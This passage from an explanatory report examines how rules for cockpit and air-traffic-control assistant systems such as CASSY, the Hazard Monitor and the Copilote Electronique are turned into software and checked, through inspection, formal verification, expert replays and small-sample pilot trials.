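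The argument against the exception is that the machine may misjudge the danger or protect the wrong thing. Billings describes electronic engine controllers that cut an engine to idle if it turned too fast, whether or not the other engines were working. He calls this potentially "insubordinate" because it might save an engine but lose the aircraft.

A pilot and an automated system can also make opposing control inputs. At Nagoya in 1994, the crew of an Airbus A300 pushed the nose down while the autopilot was trimming it up. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The accident was one reason the FAA (1996) studied crews and cockpit automation.

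Automation can also limit a pilot's control by blocking a command. When Billings was writing, some airliners had flight controls that prevented pilots from exceeding set limits. He objected that pilots occasionally need to exceed them. In one incident, the crew of a modern wide-body aircraft avoided a collision by turning abruptly at 50 degrees of bank. In several others, pilots exceeded the legal limits on acceleration, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. He preferred "soft limits", which resist the pilot but allow a deliberate override.

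Whether automatic takeover saves lives depends on how often it happens by mistake and how dangerous the mistakes are. Suppose that, in ten million flights, ten crews would fly into the ground without reacting, and the system would save nine of them but also take control wrongly on 100 of those flights. If one wrong takeover in a hundred causes a crash, the system prevents nine crashes and causes one. If one in ten does, the system causes ten crashes, more than it prevents.

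A designer can improve those odds by making the system wait. Zenyuh and colleagues would allow a takeover when recovery from an imminent impact exceeds the pilot's "physical and cognitive abilities", but this requires the kind of judgement about the pilot's mind that they had advised against. The time left before impact is much easier to calculate. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls up only at almost the last possible moment. By then, an alert pilot who meant to avoid the ground would normally have pulled up, and a pilot who disagrees with the system can override it.

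## How is a general rule turned into behaviour a computer can carry out?

A pilot understands roughly what "never seize control" means, but for a computer, designers must also specify which controls the rule covers, under what conditions it applies, and how to measure those conditions.

### Narrowing one rule

Many of the rules that pilots proposed for the Pilot's Associate depended on abstract terms such as "stress" and "high pilot mental workload". Zenyuh and colleagues considered discarding these rules, or replacing the vague terms with something measurable, such as whether the aircraft is entering unusually crowded airspace. But crowded airspace only approximates high workload. They preferred to tie each rule to a situation that software can recognise without judgement, such as final approach.

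Their procedure starts from a general principle and adds context on each pass. It ends with a specific authorization, which states exactly when the system may act and what it may do. They demonstrated it on the ban on seizing control:

| Version | Content | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system never takes control from the pilot | Which controls |
| 2 | It never takes flight control, except to save the pilot's life | What counts as a threat to life |
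| 3 | It never takes over thrust or flight management unless the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot cannot recover it | "About to", and what the pilot is capable of |
| 4 | If the aircraft's path and configuration mean it will soon hit the ground, and recovery takes more than the pilot's physical and cognitive abilities, the system may recover the aircraft and hold it straight and level | "Soon", and the pilot's abilities |

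The last version of the rule replaces the ban with a permission. This suits a programmer because the software cannot act until all the listed conditions are true.

The rule's meaning also changed between versions 2 and 3. Version 2 would let the system act against any threat to the pilot's life, including a collision with another aircraft or a loss of oxygen, whereas version 3 covers only collision with the ground. Version 3 also restricts only thrust and flight management, so, read literally, it no longer stops the system from moving the control surfaces.

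Zenyuh and colleagues wrote that "imminent ground impact" and "pilot capability" needed further refinement, but the final version defines neither. An engineer could define imminent ground impact with a calculation. If an aircraft is descending at 100 feet per second and needs 200 feet to pull out, a system with a 100-foot margin has to act 300 feet above the ground, three seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

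The software could check whether the pilot has begun to pull up by that point, rather than assess the pilot's abilities. The permitted action also needs revising, because holding the aircraft straight and level is safe over a plain but could fly it into the next ridge in a valley.

### The Hazard Monitor

The same team used this method for the Hazard Monitor, a prototype that came out of the Pilot's Associate work and continued with NASA sponsorship. It tracked the crew's actions and alerted them to unexpected ones before these caused harm. One of its principles was to help the pilot manage significant changes of altitude.

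An altimeter works out altitude from air pressure, so the crew has to give it a reference pressure. At low altitude they set the local pressure, which makes the altimeter show height above sea level. Above the *transition altitude*, all crews set the same standard pressure so that their altimeters agree. The transition altitude is 18,000 feet in the United States and, according to Zenyuh and colleagues, 6,000 feet in some parts of Europe. A crew that forgets to change the setting while descending can be dangerously low. If the local pressure is 20 hectopascals below standard, the aircraft will be about 550 feet lower than the altimeter shows.

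To turn the principle into software, the team defined "in flight" as the time between the weight coming off the wheels and returning to them. They defined the relevant part of a climb or descent as passing the transition altitude, and chose points 500 feet above and below it where the software could intervene. It could respond by continuing to monitor, enhancing a display or warning the crew. One way to assign these responses is:

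```
start when the weight comes off the wheels
stop when the weight is back on the wheels

T = transition altitude in this region

if climbing:    correct setting = standard pressure
if descending:  correct setting = local pressure

500 ft before T:  if the setting is not correct, highlight it
500 ft after T:   if the setting is still not correct, warn the crew
at other times:   keep monitoring
```

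Suppose an aircraft over the United States is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute and passes 17,500 feet with the local pressure still set. The crew has done nothing wrong yet, so the software only highlights the setting. If they still haven't changed it thirty seconds later, at 18,500 feet, the software warns them.

Even this rule needs more detail before an airline could use it everywhere. In Europe, for example, descending crews change the setting at a separate transition level, which depends on the pressure that day, so a single value of T would not be enough.

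The Hazard Monitor groups its expectations into networks, each with its own conditions for starting and stopping. For example, the altitude network is inactive while the aircraft taxis, so it can't distract the crew with an irrelevant warning.

### How CASSY's modules carry Onken's requirements

Onken's group did not write a separate authorization for each situation, but relied on CASSY's comparison of expected with observed crew actions. Gerlach and Onken link its modules to the two requirements, guiding attention and relieving overload:

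| Module | What it does | Requirement it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Flight Planner | Calculates the whole flight plan and revises it when something changes | Both |
| Piloting Expert | Works out which crew actions the plan calls for now | Attention |
| Pilot Intent and Error Recognition | Compares expected and observed actions, and classes a deviation as an error or a change of intent | Both |
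| Monitors of flight status, environment and aircraft systems | Supply the current situation to the other modules | Both |
| Dialogue Manager | Decides which message the crew gets first, and in what form | Attention |
| Execution Aid | Carries out tasks the crew asks for, such as changing a radio frequency | Overload |

The Piloting Expert contains the model of the crew. In AGARD's *Combat Automation for Airborne Weapon Systems* (1993), the proceedings of a NATO research symposium, Wittig and Onken describe how CASSY used this model, which had separate tolerances for the individual pilot's habits, for standard behaviour and for danger. A departure from standard behaviour might prompt only advice, while a hazardous one prompted a warning, according to Robson, Fairbanks and Shorthose's *Feasibility Study into an Intelligent Flight Path Monitor* (1995), a report for Britain's Civil Aviation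 Authority.

Here is how an altitude deviation would pass through the modules, with invented figures:

1. A controller clears the aircraft to descend to 5,000 feet. CASSY's speech recogniser picks up the pilot's acknowledgement, and the flight planner adds the new altitude to the plan.
2. The flight-status monitor identifies the current leg. The Piloting Expert then expects the aircraft to level off at 5,000 feet, with a standard tolerance of 150 feet and a danger boundary at 4,700 feet.
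3. The aircraft passes 4,840 feet, still descending at 20 feet per second. Intent and Error Recognition detects that it is outside the standard tolerance and checks the trend. If the aircraft were already climbing back, the module would take no further action.
4. The Dialogue Manager ranks the altitude message above a routine one about a radio frequency. A synthetic voice says "check altitude", and the same words appear on the display.
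5. Intent and Error Recognition watches for a reaction. If the crew levels off and climbs back, it treats the deviation as an error. If they do nothing for a set time, it treats the deviation as intentional and looks for a reason.

Onken's "clear-cut specifications" therefore depend on figures for the tolerances, the danger boundary and the waiting time. Without them, a programmer can't determine from the attention requirement whether 160 feet matters.

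The process also depends on its first step, getting controllers' clearances into CASSY, which Robson and colleagues considered the weakest part of the system. If the recogniser transcribed "five thousand" as "nine thousand", the crew would get a warning for obeying the controller, even if every later module worked perfectly. The researchers expected a digital data link with air traffic control to solve this problem.

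### How CASSY told an error from a change of plan

A crew that doesn't react to a warning may not have noticed it, so Wittig and Onken seem too optimistic in believing that warning the crew and then waiting would identify intentional behaviour "almost unambiguously". Robson and colleagues point out that spoken warnings are among the first things a crew misses under high workload, which is why CASSY also displayed its messages as text.

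Waiting can also be dangerous. In the example above, a ten-second wait would take the aircraft down another 200 feet to 4,640 feet, below the danger boundary. The software should therefore wait less when the aircraft is closer to danger or approaching it faster.

If the crew doesn't react, the software looks for a reason in a closed list of intentions. AGARD's proceedings give five possibilities:

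- Fly through a conflict area, such as a thunderstorm, and return to the plan
- Fly around it and return to the plan
- Head for a new waypoint without returning to the original plan
- React to a system failure
- Break off a take-off or final approach

The software first scores the likely intentions from the situation alone, before considering what the pilot has done. For a known thunderstorm, the scores depend on how far away it is:

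| Where the storm is | Fly through it | Fly around it | Head for a new waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is already in it | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Ahead on the current leg | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| On the next leg | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

These scores are *certainty factors*, which typically run from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The software then adjusts them according to the pilot's actions and selects the most likely intention.

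Suppose the storm is ahead on the current leg and the pilot turns right. Suppose this counts +0.5 towards flying around the storm, +0.5 towards a new waypoint and −0.5 towards flying through. Under the usual arithmetic for certainty factors, two positive scores *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*, so flying around the storm gets 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.65. When two scores have opposite signs, their sum is divided by one minus the smaller absolute value, so the new waypoint gets 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. Flying through gets −0.65.

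The software would infer that the pilot is flying around the storm. If he kept the new heading long after passing the storm, it would become more likely that he is flying to a new waypoint.

Once the software has inferred the pilot's intention, it can have the flight plan changed to match. In the simulator demonstration that Robson and colleagues describe, CASSY first prompted the pilot to confirm or reject its guess, for example that he was avoiding a thunderstorm. This prevents a wrong guess from changing the plan without the pilot knowing, but it gives a busy pilot another question to answer.

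The closed list of intentions is a more serious limitation. A pilot might slow down in cruise to avoid circling on arrival while the destination runway is closed. None of the five intentions fits this case. The software can postpone its decision, but it can't identify an intention that isn't on the list.

Lenz and Onken accepted that crews would sometimes act on factors the designers had not considered. CAMA treats an unexpected crew action as new input and runs through its loop again. It can then take account of what the aircraft is doing, even if it still can't identify the reason.

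### The layers of the Copilote Electronique

Joubert and colleagues draw the Copilote Electronique as a pyramid, with sensors, computers and data storage at the bottom. The next layer assesses what their data mean for the aircraft's systems, the mission and the tactical situation. Above it, a decision layer manages the response in each of these areas, and a module close to the pilot selects the relevant information to present.

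Each layer should pass up less information than it receives. Hundreds of radar measurements might become one assessment, that a missile site will detect the aircraft in 40 seconds. The decision layer might turn this into two possible routes, which the pilot sees as two lines on a map.

Five companies were building the modules, so the project needed a common language in which the modules could exchange plans and goals. Joubert and colleagues expected that maintaining the language's glossary would take great effort.

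Suppose the module for enemy fighters proposes a left turn and the module for ground threats proposes a right turn. To choose between them, the software needs the purpose of each turn, the time it must start and the consequence of not making it. If one company expresses urgency as seconds until impact and another uses a scale from one to five, the software can't compare the two proposals, even if each is sound.

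The architecture was meant to coordinate its modules through a shared estimate of what the pilot is trying to do. Sharing an estimate makes the modules less likely to add to the pilot's workload with advice that doesn't fit those intentions, but a wrong estimate would affect all of them.

The earlier research software also had to coordinate parts that ran at the same time. Deblon and colleagues let these parts exchange messages marked "ordinary" or "express", with express messages taking precedence. A part could also send a query and continue working until it needed the answer, so one slow calculation didn't have to stop everything else.

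In their missile example, a *local level* first abandons the current task and starts an escape procedure, and a *global level* then reassesses the rest of the mission. They had observed pilots responding in this order.

### Knowledge before specification

Engineers often draw a software project as a V. They start at the top left with a specification, work down through increasingly detailed design to the code, then go up the other side as they test larger and larger parts. This approach assumes that somebody can write a clear specification at the start. Joubert and colleagues thought that assumption contributed to later disappointment in pilot assistance, because the developers didn't yet know enough about how pilots worked.

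The team uses an inverted version of the V-model of software development. On the way up, the team collects knowledge from interviews and mission scenarios and organises it into a conceptual model that experts can verify. On the way down, software engineers turn that model into a functional model, a design and finally code. The team then validates the result in simulation.

For example, busy pilots postpone the fuel check. A project that started with a specification might set the simpler but more annoying requirement of a reminder at the end of every leg. In the French cycle, the programmer would never receive that requirement, because the conceptual model would already describe the check as a task that can wait until a certain time. The functional model would then need the task's duration, its deadline and the pilot's current activity.

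Zenyuh and colleagues' procedure covers only the descending half of this cycle because it starts from an already accepted principle. It is quicker if the principle is right. The French cycle takes much longer and requires experts throughout the project, but it gives the team a better chance of discovering that the principle is wrong.

Joubert and colleagues also described the project's early work using a spiral model, in which a team repeats a cycle of analysis, planning and development. At the start they had identified three risks: they might not capture enough expertise, the technology might be immature, and French industry might be unable to integrate it into an aircraft. A survey of other programmes and exchanges with the American team helped them assess these risks before full development began.

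### What narrowing loses

The more precisely a rule describes a situation, the more easily it can fail to serve its purpose. For example, the rule that the landing gear should be extended on final approach is easy to program and almost always right. But a crew preparing to land on water normally keeps the gear up, because extended wheels can catch the water. An assistant following the rule would then warn the crew against the correct action during an emergency.

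A designer can add an exception for landing on water, but the software then has to detect when the crew intends to do this. The crew could press a button, which adds a task in an emergency, or the software could infer their intention, which brings back the uncertainty the narrow rule was supposed to avoid.

A broad principle such as "help the crew land safely" covers both cases, but only a person can apply it as written. Designers could record the principle next to each narrow rule so that whoever later revises the software knows the rule's purpose. This wouldn't help the computer in flight, but it would make a bad exception easier to spot.

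Every additional condition also costs money, because people have to obtain the knowledge, encode it and update it whenever procedures or equipment change. Robson and colleagues report an estimate of £20 million to £50 million for developing a commercial version of CASSY. This includes the quality assurance needed for certification as well as the cost of the knowledge.

Better tools can reduce the work of encoding, as Miller and Riley's did for tactical plans. CASSY's developers instead wrote their software from scratch in the general-purpose languages C and C++, because they thought the existing tools for knowledge-based systems were too slow for real-time use. This choice may have given up some of the readability that makes such systems attractive. Few pilots can check a rule written in C, so somebody has to maintain a plain-language version for the experts and make sure it still matches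 the code.

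## How can a system's behaviour be checked against the rules?

Checking an assistant involves three separate questions:

- Does the software match its specification?
- Does its behaviour obey the ergonomic rule?
- Does obeying the rule help the crew?

The Hazard Monitor's altimeter warning shows how a system can pass one check and fail another. Software that warns the crew 500 feet past the transition altitude matches its specification. But Europe uses a separate transition level for descents, so the same warning could come at the wrong height there and break the principle of helping crews manage altitude changes. Even a warning at the right height might not help if crews start waiting for it instead of checking the altimeter setting themselves.

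Ordinary software tests compare outputs with the specification. The other methods answer different questions:

| Method | Matches the specification? | Obeys the rule? | Helps the crew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection by checklist | No | Partly, by exposing gaps in the design | No |
| Replaying missions for expert pilots | Partly | Yes, for the missions replayed | Only in the experts' opinion |
| Simulation with a computer model of the pilot | No | Partly, for rules about time and workload | Only as a prediction |
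| Formal verification, a mathematical search of possible behaviour | Yes | Yes, if somebody can write the rule in logic | No |
| Human-in-the-loop trial, in which pilots use the system | Partly | Yes, in the situations flown | Yes, for those pilots and situations |

### Inspecting the design

Inspection is the method that takes the least effort because it needs only a description of the system. Sherwood-Jones, an engineer at BAeSEMA, proposed a checklist for it in Taylor and Reising. The checklist starts with screening questions, such as these, to decide whether a system needs this kind of inspection. Would its output change if the priorities of the mission changed? Does it reconcile conflicting data? Does it explain its actions? Do experienced people do the job better than people straight out of training? The answers would be mostly "yes" for a diversion planner and nearly all "no" for an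 autopilot holding a heading.

Systems that need inspection then go through four sets of checks, which Sherwood-Jones adapted from research on human teams. The problems in this table are invented:

| Perspective | What the inspector checks | Problem in a diversion planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Goals are clear, and the team can compare options fast enough | It ranks airports without knowing that a passenger needs a hospital |
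| Empirical | Evidence arrives in time, and somebody can trace and explain each decision | Nobody can find out why it dropped an airport from the list |
| Consensual | Every member of the team has a say | The first officer has no way to enter an objection |
| Political | The team can adapt, and respects the priorities of people outside it | It chooses an airport that controllers have closed to diversions |

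The checklist assesses how the team makes decisions rather than the outcomes, which makes sense because outcomes depend partly on luck. But it has no pass marks, and an inspector can tick "explains its decisions" even if nobody has time to read the assistant's explanations.

Sherwood-Jones called the list tentative and thought the field was at an early stage. He compared the field with research on how aircraft handle, where engineers took a quarter of a century to turn pilots' impressions into measurable specifications. A discussion group at the same workshop noted that there were no methods for testing a pilot and an assistant as a unit. The group gave the issue high priority but did not get to it.

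Javaux and colleagues proposed a more detailed inspection for automation that acts by itself:

1. List every way the pilot and the machine can share the work. Either one may do the whole job, they may work on separate parts, or they may both work on the same part.
2. For each arrangement, find out who can switch to another one, and who can hand over a task while the arrangement lasts.
3. Check each arrangement against a list of principles. For example, the pilot should be able to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next, stop it, and know which situations it can handle.

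Step 2 might have prevented an incident they cite. A crew was descending on final approach when a controller told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees left. The crew could not deselect the autopilot's approach mode, and neither of the modes they tried instead would engage, so they turned the automatic systems off. An inspector reviewing the design on paper would have found the problem by asking how a pilot leaves approach mode.

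The principles don't apply equally to every arrangement. A stabiliser makes corrections much faster than a pilot could, so the pilot doesn't need to predict each one, but does need to know that the stabiliser is reliable and working within its limits. When an assistant infers the pilot's intention and changes the route, both are working on the same plan, so the inspector should check that the pilot learns of every change and can reverse it. Javaux and colleagues described their method as still under development. It has no thresholds, so two inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same cockpit.

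### Replaying missions for expert pilots

Once some software exists, pilots can look at what it actually does. Joubert and colleagues don't describe the simulator sessions in which pilots would correct the Copilote Electronique's knowledge, but a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Replay a mission and stop it just before the assistant gives advice.
2. Ask the pilot what he would do now.
3. Show him the advice and ask whether he would accept it, and why.
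4. Trace any objection to the piece of knowledge that caused it, and correct that.
5. Run all the earlier missions again.

Step 2 comes before step 3 because pilots who have already seen a plausible plan may convince themselves that it is right. Step 5 is needed because a correction can cause a new fault. For example, if engineers delay the fuel reminder until an evasion is over, it may come too late when the evasion is very long.

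The team also needs missions that the developers have never seen, or the software may handle only the test missions well. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic training course for British air traffic controllers to test AI controllers. Developers can practise on about 30 exercises, but the examination exercises stay hidden from the software, as they do from human trainees.

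Their work also shows that written comments can help developers see what to change when a score alone would not. After the examination in January 2025, the assessor reported that a rule-based controller called Hawk detected conflicting traffic but made only short-term plans. The developers changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. When Hawk took the examination again in August, its planning was satisfactory.

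A team can even start checking before it has any software by having a person play the assistant. Olson and Lynch did this in a study in the Taylor and Reising volume, and they consider the method acceptable if the person comes from the same user group as the pilots being tested. But a person can interpret an ambiguous request and notice a misunderstanding, so the method tests the idea of an assistant under better conditions than real software would provide.

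Replays show whether pilots find the advice acceptable when they have time to think about it, but not whether they could use it in flight.

### Getting test criteria from a model of the work

ERATO was a French project to build an electronic assistant for air traffic controllers who handle aircraft in cruise. *Improving Air Traffic Control* (Gaillard and Leroux, 1994) explains how the team derived its test criteria from a model of how controllers think.

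According to the model, controllers assume that each aircraft will behave normally. They might expect a flight to Paris Orly to start descending about 30 nautical miles before a certain point, and ignore any conflict that would arise only if it descended earlier. To stay safe, they watch a few "sentry parameters", values that would show an assumption was wrong. In heavy traffic, they may stop watching these values. Assessing a conflict normally takes less than a minute, but in heavy traffic it can stretch over seven or eight minutes because the controller keeps having to switch to other problems.

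The team designed each tool to relieve a particular weak point, so it also knew what to test:

| Weak point in heavy traffic | Tool | What a test should show |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers stop watching sentry parameters | A filter that shows only the aircraft relevant to one problem | They keep watching them |
| They remain unsure whether two aircraft will conflict | A display of where the aircraft should be at a later time | They settle the question earlier |
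| They forget the right moment to act | A reminder when an aircraft reaches a chosen point | They act in time |
| Two controllers working together see the situation differently | A way to send the filtered picture to the other controller | Both have the same problems in mind |

If a controller still acts too late, the team knows to look at the reminder. A general measure, such as the number of aircraft handled in an hour, would show that there was a problem but not its cause. The team also planned to check that the tools did not interfere with what controllers already did well, such as coping with unexpected situations.

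The filter needed particularly careful testing because it could hide an aircraft that the controller needed to see. It used about 3,000 rules to choose the relevant aircraft. Even with more than 25 aircraft in the sector, it never selected more than 12 for one problem, which is below the 15 or so that a controller can handle efficiently. The rules depended on the controller working in a normal way, so another part of the software checked the traffic against this assumption and gave a warning when the filter no longer fitted. Testers had to show that this check caught every mismatch without giving the controller too many warnings.

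Gaillard and Leroux planned to have two separate teams validate the rules, one for software dependability and the other for human factors. The project team would then test each tool alone, find out in which situations it helped, and test all the tools together, because combining tools can create problems that none of them has alone. When the paper was written, the project team had checked the model by observing controllers in demanding simulations and presented the design to more than 180 qualified controllers. It had tried the rules on the most common problems but had not yet validated the rules.

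The same approach would work for the Copilote Electronique. For example, a test could measure how often busy pilots forget a postponed fuel check with and without the assistant.

### Simulating the pilot

Designers can use a computer model of the pilot to detect an overload before building a cockpit. AGARD's *A Designer's Guide to Human Performance Modelling* (1998) covers 13 such models. One common type, the *task network*, breaks a job into small tasks and gives each a range of completion times and a probability of success. The computer then simulates the job many times with different values.

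The simplest result is the time a job requires divided by the time available. A ratio above 1.0 means the pilot cannot finish in time, and AGARD treats values between 0.85 and 1.0 as a sign of possible trouble.

In an invented example, an assistant proposes a new route 20 seconds before the turn. The pilot needs 18 seconds on average to respond: 4 to notice the proposal, 9 to understand it, and 5 to accept it and start the turn. The ratio of time needed to time available is 0.9. If the response time has a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the pilot will be too late in about one run in four. If the assistant proposes the route 5 seconds earlier, the ratio falls to 0.72 and the pilot is late in about one run in a hundred.

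The second result depends heavily on the spread of 3 seconds. If the spread were 5 seconds, the pilot would still be late in about one run in twelve. But AGARD lists the variability of human performance, along with accuracy and decision-making, among the things that models predict poorly. Workload models are also less mature than other kinds, and researchers disagree about how many tasks a person can do at once without interference.

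AGARD lists certification as one use of these models. Given those weaknesses, the models seem better suited to comparing two designs or finding the busiest moment of a mission, which designers can then test with real pilots.

### Searching for every possible surprise

Simulator sessions cover only a tiny share of the situations that could arise. In Wise, Hopkin and Garland's *Human Factors Certification of Advanced Aviation Technologies* (1994), Small and Rouse distinguish evaluation, which can show that a system behaves correctly, from certification, which must show that it can *only* behave correctly. Formal verification comes closest to meeting that stricter standard.

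Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes how to apply model checking to a cockpit. Engineers describe the automation as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. They do the same for the pilot's *mental model*, which is what the pilot believes the automation will do. A program called a model checker then searches all possible sequences of events for one in which the two descriptions do not match.

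*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* demonstrates the technique on a known surprise in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner, called "kill-the-capture". In simplified form, it goes like this:

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot believes |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects 5,000 feet and starts a climb | Climbs, ready to level off at 5,000 feet | The same |
| The aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Starts levelling off, and is no longer waiting for the altitude | It is still ready to level off |
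| The pilot changes the rate of climb | Stops levelling off and climbs, with no altitude to stop at | It will climb at the new rate, then level off |
| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Keeps climbing | It should be level |

Since the checker gives the exact sequence, the designers can see where to intervene. They could keep the selected altitude active, add a warning or change the training.

The result depends on how accurately the mental model reflects what pilots believe. Rushby suggests getting the model from human factors experts, training materials or simple requirements. But a real pilot may have misunderstood the manual, and the checker will not find a surprise that depends on a belief missing from the model.

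Size is another problem. A system with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Engineers therefore have to simplify, and may leave out the detail that causes the surprise. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) discusses such limits and trade-offs for a programmable device. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the search with a simulation to find surprises early in the design.

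A proof also depends on what the engineers assume about the pilot's behaviour. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) verified a design in which the software alerts the pilot to an unreliable sensor and learns from the pilot's response. The design relied on the pilot always responding. When the researchers allowed the pilot not to respond, the system violated two of its requirements. Busy pilots miss alerts, so engineers should routinely repeat a proof for cases where the pilot stays silent, responds late or presses the wrong button.

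Testers can check an assistant based on a language model by writing the rules in logic and comparing each recorded run against them, since the assistant has no short list of states to search. Yuan and colleagues did this in 2026, turning clauses from two aircraft handbooks into 259 safety constraints. For example, after using the extinguisher on an electrical fire, the crew must not open the cabin vents until the fire is out. If a model opens them too early, the violation remains recorded even if the model closes them again.

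Yuan and colleagues also checked that every task was possible and that a program couldn't pass it by doing nothing. A reference solution had to score full marks without violating a constraint, and a program that did nothing had to score zero.

Each model attempted each task three times. The best model had an overall success rate of 72.6%, but it succeeded all three times in only 53.4% of the tasks. One successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that such an assistant will succeed again. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the assistant helps a crew, because the simulated pilot who is flying gives one instruction at the start and does nothing after that.

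### Trials with pilots

Only a human-in-the-loop trial can show directly whether an assistant helps. In a typical design, each pilot flies similar missions with and without it. Half the pilots start with the assistant and half without, so that practice effects aren't mistaken for effects of the assistant. Some missions should include wrong, late or missing advice.

Testers usually want four kinds of measurement:

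- **Workload.** Pilots can rate it after each flight, or testers can give them a small extra task and see when they start neglecting it.
- **Situation awareness.** AGARD describes asking pilots questions during the mission, such as where the nearest threat is or what the automation is doing, and comparing the answers with the facts. Experts first have to choose which facts matter. Pilots can also rate their own awareness, which is easier to arrange in a real aircraft, but they may not know what they have missed.
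- **Timing.** Testers should separately record when the event occurred, when the message appeared, when the pilot decided and when the pilot acted. This shows whether a delay came from the software or from the time needed to understand it.
- **Reliance.** Testers should count how often pilots accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. A pilot who accepts 95% of the good proposals may seem to trust the assistant about the right amount, until it turns out that he also accepts 80% of the bad ones.

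Realistic tests are hard to create. *AIRHILT* (2025), a test environment for systems that detect conflicts between aircraft, lets pilots and controllers take part in the simulation. According to its description, public data contain few safety-critical events, so evaluators have to construct scenarios with experts' help, and a gap remains between these scenarios and real incidents. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they may watch the assistant more closely than they would after many uneventful flights.

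### A test table for four of the French rules

This table shows how a team could test four of IMASSA's nine rules. All the thresholds and numbers of tests are invented.

| Rule | What to observe | How to test it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the pilot anticipate | Time between the assistant's forecast and the last moment the pilot can usefully act | Replay 40 missions with headwinds, fuel leaks and new threats | At least 60 seconds in 36 of the 40 missions, and no more than one false forecast per flying hour |
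| Be consistent | Whether the same situation produces the same advice | Run 200 pairs of situations that pilots have already judged equivalent | The same options in the same order in all 200 pairs |
| Know and respect its own limits | Whether it withholds advice when its knowledge doesn't apply | Run 50 situations outside its limits, such as an unknown missile, and 50 inside them | No recommendation in any of the 50 outside, and a recommendation in at least 45 of the 50 inside |
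| Fit the dialogue to the situation and workload | When messages appear and whether the pilot acts on them | Have 21 pilots evade a missile in a simulator while a routine message and an urgent one are waiting | No routine message during the evasion, and all 21 pilots act on the urgent one in time |

Three of the tests each contain two conditions, and meeting one makes the other harder to meet. Without the limit on false forecasts, an assistant could pass the anticipation test by predicting every possible mishap. Similarly, an assistant could respect its limits by never giving advice, and avoid interrupting by never speaking.

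The consistency test has only one condition, so an assistant that always gave the same bad advice would pass it. This is acceptable as long as another test covers the quality of the advice.

The tests for anticipation, consistency and limits need no pilots in the simulator, so engineers can repeat them after every change to the software. They show only that the assistant complies with the rules. To find out whether 60 seconds of warning helps, the team would have to give pilots different amounts of warning and compare their flying. If 30 seconds worked just as well and produced fewer false forecasts, the team should change the threshold.

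### What a trial with 21 pilots can establish

Even if all 21 pilots in the dialogue test act on the urgent message in time, the test does not show that every pilot would. A group of 21 could easily all succeed even if some other pilots would fail.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen pilot succeeds is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 21 independent pilots all succeed is (1 − *p*)²¹. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

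(1 − *p*)²¹ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 13%. If one of the 21 pilots had failed, the upper limit would be about 21%.

| Pilots tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To show that fewer than one pilot in a thousand would fail, a team would need to test 2,995 pilots without a failure, which is more than any programme can afford. Having the same 21 pilots fly ten missions each doesn't help much, because a pilot who understands the message once will probably understand it again. The extra missions mainly test a wider range of situations.

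Small trials are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If a message confuses half of all pilots, a trial with 21 pilots will almost certainly reveal the problem. If it confuses one in twenty, there is about a one in three chance that none of the 21 will be confused.

Software tests can cover far more cases than tests with pilots. With no failures in 200 pairs, the consistency test gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on the failure rate, provided the pairs are a fair sample of what happens in flight. A computer could run 20,000 pairs overnight. It makes sense to test everything possible without pilots and use pilots only for questions that require them.

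### Who should judge when experts disagree?

Some of the tests in the table still depend on opinion. Someone has to decide which situations are equivalent, which messages are urgent and whether a forecast was false. For rules such as respecting the pilot's logic, the whole test may depend on expert judgement.

Carvell and colleagues measured how closely experts agree. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by AI controllers. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's *W*, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This was far better than chance, and they were as consistent about the AI controllers as about the trainees. But the agreement was only moderate, even though the instructors teach the same course to the same standard, so fighter pilots with different tactics might agree less.

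In the actual examination, an instructor watches each of three runs, grades each skill on a four-point scale and gives written reasons. A separate certified assessor then reads all the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory.

Using this procedure, the assessor found a problem that an automatic measurement would have missed. Both AI controllers kept aircraft the required distance apart throughout, yet the assessor graded their safety unsatisfactory. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, but the AI controllers sometimes gave instructions that relied on a later correction.

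Experts can also mark a system down for being unfamiliar. Hawk, whose rules came from interviews with experts, scored higher for controlling technique than Falcon, which searches for optimal paths. Carvell and colleagues explain that Falcon's solutions looked less like the techniques taught on the course. Unfamiliarity is a fair reason for a low mark if a colleague has to follow what the system is doing, but not if the judges are assessing whether the solution is safe. Judges should therefore grade familiarity and safety separately.

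IMASSA was to verify compliance with its own rules. It knew better than anybody what they meant, but it also had an interest in their success. Judges who neither wrote the rules nor supplied the software's knowledge would be better, and they should include some novices, since two of the rules are partly for novices' benefit. In Wise and colleagues' volume, Westrum suggests that air traffic control should have "test controllers", like the test pilots who evaluate new aircraft. People with similar experience of both the job and testing could evaluate cockpit assistants.

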